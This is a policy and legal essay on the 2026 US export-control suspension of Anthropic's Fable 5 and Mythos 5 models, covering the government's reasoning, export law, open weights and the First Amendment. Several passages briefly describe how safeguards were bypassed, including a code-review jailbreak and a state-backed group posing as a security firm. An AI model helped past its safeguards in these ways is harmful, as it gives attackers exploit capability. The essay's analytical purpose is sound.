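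The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed partners and their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were involved. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands) and that Lutnick was satisfied with the safeguards. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

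Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a licensing term, although Congress had passed no law requiring approval of AI models.

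### What each side said had happened

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export control as a last resort when it refused.

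Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic objected that if such a finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, the same standard would halt new models across the industry. By 30 June, the company had added that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

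The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, which testers can check. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is true of the old safeguards, the department needed to explain why they weren't good enough.

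### Which danger officials had in mind

| What officials did | The danger this implies |
|---|---|
| Cited a power over emerging technologies | The model's ability |
| Cited a rule on military-intelligence users | Military value to an adversary |
| Acted after a report of a jailbreak | Misuse by people who get past the safeguards |
| Barred every foreign national | None of these clearly |
| Let listed partners use Mythos 5 again | Misuse, judged by who the user is |
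| Let the public use Fable 5 again after a new filter | Misuse, judged by the safeguards |

If Commerce had judged the models by ability alone, it would have had reason to act when they came out on 9 June and no reason to relent three weeks later. Anthropic added a filter but didn't report making the underlying model worse at hacking. The filter would have made no difference under the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model, which disregarded safeguards.

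The models' military value could explain the legal citation but not the scope of the restriction. According to the Harvard essay, Lutnick didn't identify any military-intelligence use that the models would enable. He also placed a Canadian employee of a legal software firm under the same restriction as a Russian intelligence officer.

The risk of misuse best explains the order, because it accounts for both the timing and the terms on which the models came back. But nationality was an odd thing to regulate. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, it could have complied fully while American criminals kept using the jailbreak. Officials seem to have been worried about a weak safeguard and to have used a law that let them regulate only who received the product. The order made more sense as a safety measure in practice than it did as written, and only because Anthropic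 couldn't sort its customers.

### The case for acting quickly

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials think a jailbreak may give foreigners access to dangerous hacking skills, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. Customers losing a model for a few weeks is reversible, unlike a foreign agency obtaining an exploit.

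The worry about foreign intelligence services also had a basis. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Cody recalls that in November 2025 the company reported, with high confidence, that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

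The government had few other powers. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but it calls the government's decision arbitrary and objects to using export law for a purpose it wasn't designed to serve.

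These arguments justify pausing Fable while someone checked the Amazon report. They are less convincing as grounds for pausing Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already giving only to selected partners. Officials probably also had a narrower remedy available for Fable. Anthropic now sends requests that the new filter blocks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and officials could have asked the company to do the same with every cybersecurity request until the tests were finished. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

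### Defenders and rival models

Security professionals objected mainly that the order weakened defenders. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that cybersecurity experts and executives had called for Commerce to lift the controls in an open letter. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, they argued that the controls kept developers and security teams from finding and fixing flaws before adversaries with nearly as capable AI could exploit them. A researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings told R Street, a Washington think tank, that the order was an "own goal" and that the testers had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI".

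Defensive work suffered, though the harm is hard to measure. According to Cody, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities before the shutdown. The American organisations on Lutnick's list lost access to Mythos for two weeks. Other partners waited longer, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of them, including those abroad. The new classifier has a smaller but lasting effect, as it blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable harder to use for defence.

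The other main objection was that comparable models stayed on sale. Anthropic tested several less capable models on the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could find what Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the single exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. By this measure, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

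Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered the flaws in one report. A bypass that exposes simple flaws in one program might expose harder ones in another, so the comparison doesn't settle what a determined attacker could have done with Fable. The models also weren't equal overall. Cody cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded once in ten attempts and an early version of Mythos succeeded more often. Lutnick didn't specify whether he based his order on the jailbreak or on the model's full ability, and Anthropic's argument is strong only in the first case and weak in the second.

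Singling out one company also made the motive look suspect. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Kessler confirmed that State, Defense and Energy, which normally review licence applications, hadn't reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to. According to S&P Global, he also told the committee that developers who stay outside the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409 now know that BIS can restrict their models. This fairly direct threat makes the process much less voluntary.

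### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Of the three things that Rozenshtein says Commerce might have been controlling, the weights are the easiest to regard as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on weights alone would mostly affect the company's foreign engineers, who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

The second possibility is the model's outputs. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Another Just Security commentary argues that policymakers have neglected outputs, since an adversary may not need the weights if the model will answer its questions. This would justify controls on certain answers, but not barring a Norwegian teacher from using Fable to plan lessons, unless the filters were too weak to separate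 those answers from harmless ones.

Lutnick's order restricted access itself. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry has relied on. Under these opinions, remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that House members thought BIS lacked that power.

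The Harvard essay expects Commerce to reply that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can often reconstruct source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make handing over a program a deemed export, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering a prompt one. This is the better reading of the existing rules, though Congress could change them.

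### Software at the border

Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that controls have historically worked far less well on intangible goods, such as software and data, than on physical ones. Cody's second precedent, after encryption, is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries coordinate their export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their controls. The wording also covered legitimate security testing, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and industry protested.

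Cody contrasts a trained model, which is a file that anyone can send in seconds, with chips, which are heavy, come from a few factories and are hard to smuggle in bulk. The contrast is sound for a model that has been published or stolen, but Fable had not been. Anthropic kept the weights and switched the service off in an evening, which nobody could have done to Zimmermann's encryption program. The practical difficulty with a hosted model is telling customers apart.

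Customers can also switch to other suppliers. Lawfare reported that the day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, but the order gave it a selling point. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, has seen this before with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and semiconductors. He argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, while loose ones let technology leak to China and Russia. He doubts that any technical fix is permanent, and thinks the United States does best by innovating faster than its rivals.

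### Why published weights mostly escape

The EAR exempt software that its makers have already disseminated widely, which protects the free flow of public information. Publishing a model's weights can therefore take it outside the regulations, even though this gives foreigners far more access than a chat window would. A developer might need a licence under Commerce's June theory to let a Russian officer ask a hosted model one question, but might not need one to post the whole model online.

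Closing this gap would be difficult because an export licence depends on knowing the recipient, and a publisher doesn't know who will download a file. Another Just Security commentary predicts that controls on open models would be porous, and favours matching how a model is released to the risks it poses. American law also has limited reach over foreign publishers. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best of them were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability.

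Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". One plausible chokepoint is before publication, when a single company still holds the only copy. Another is the supply of advanced chips, without which a laboratory will struggle to train the next model. Chip controls do less to limit who can run a model, since some open-weight models need specialised hardware but others fit on a personal device. Governments can also act against the publisher. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that he expected Washington to blacklist some Chinese technology companies, and reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Chinese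 restrictions could reduce the supply of these models more than any American rule.

### Licensing weights and free speech

A US rule requiring a licence before publication would raise a constitutional problem. In the 1990s EFF challenged export controls on encryption software, and the litigation helped establish that computer code is speech under the First Amendment. EFF thinks restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

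Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment treats model weights like source code. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) also says the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. It still classes limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts view with particular suspicion. An opposing Lawfare essay calls language models a form of "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinions aren't messages from any human, but that some laws on AI systems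 and weights could still be unconstitutional.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide. This is sensible because the system would have a chance of surviving if judges later hold that weights are speech, and developers would get a fair procedure either way.

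Those protections could follow the rules for film censorship. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to keep a film off the screen must act quickly, go to court and bear the burden of proof. Lutnick's order met none of these conditions. He set no deadline and gave no evidence, and a customer had to bring the lawsuit. Officials would object that a hacking model can do damage before a court can hear the case, so a licensing law could let them suspend a release for a few days on a sworn account of the danger. To extend the suspension, they would have to prove the danger to a judge, in private if necessary.
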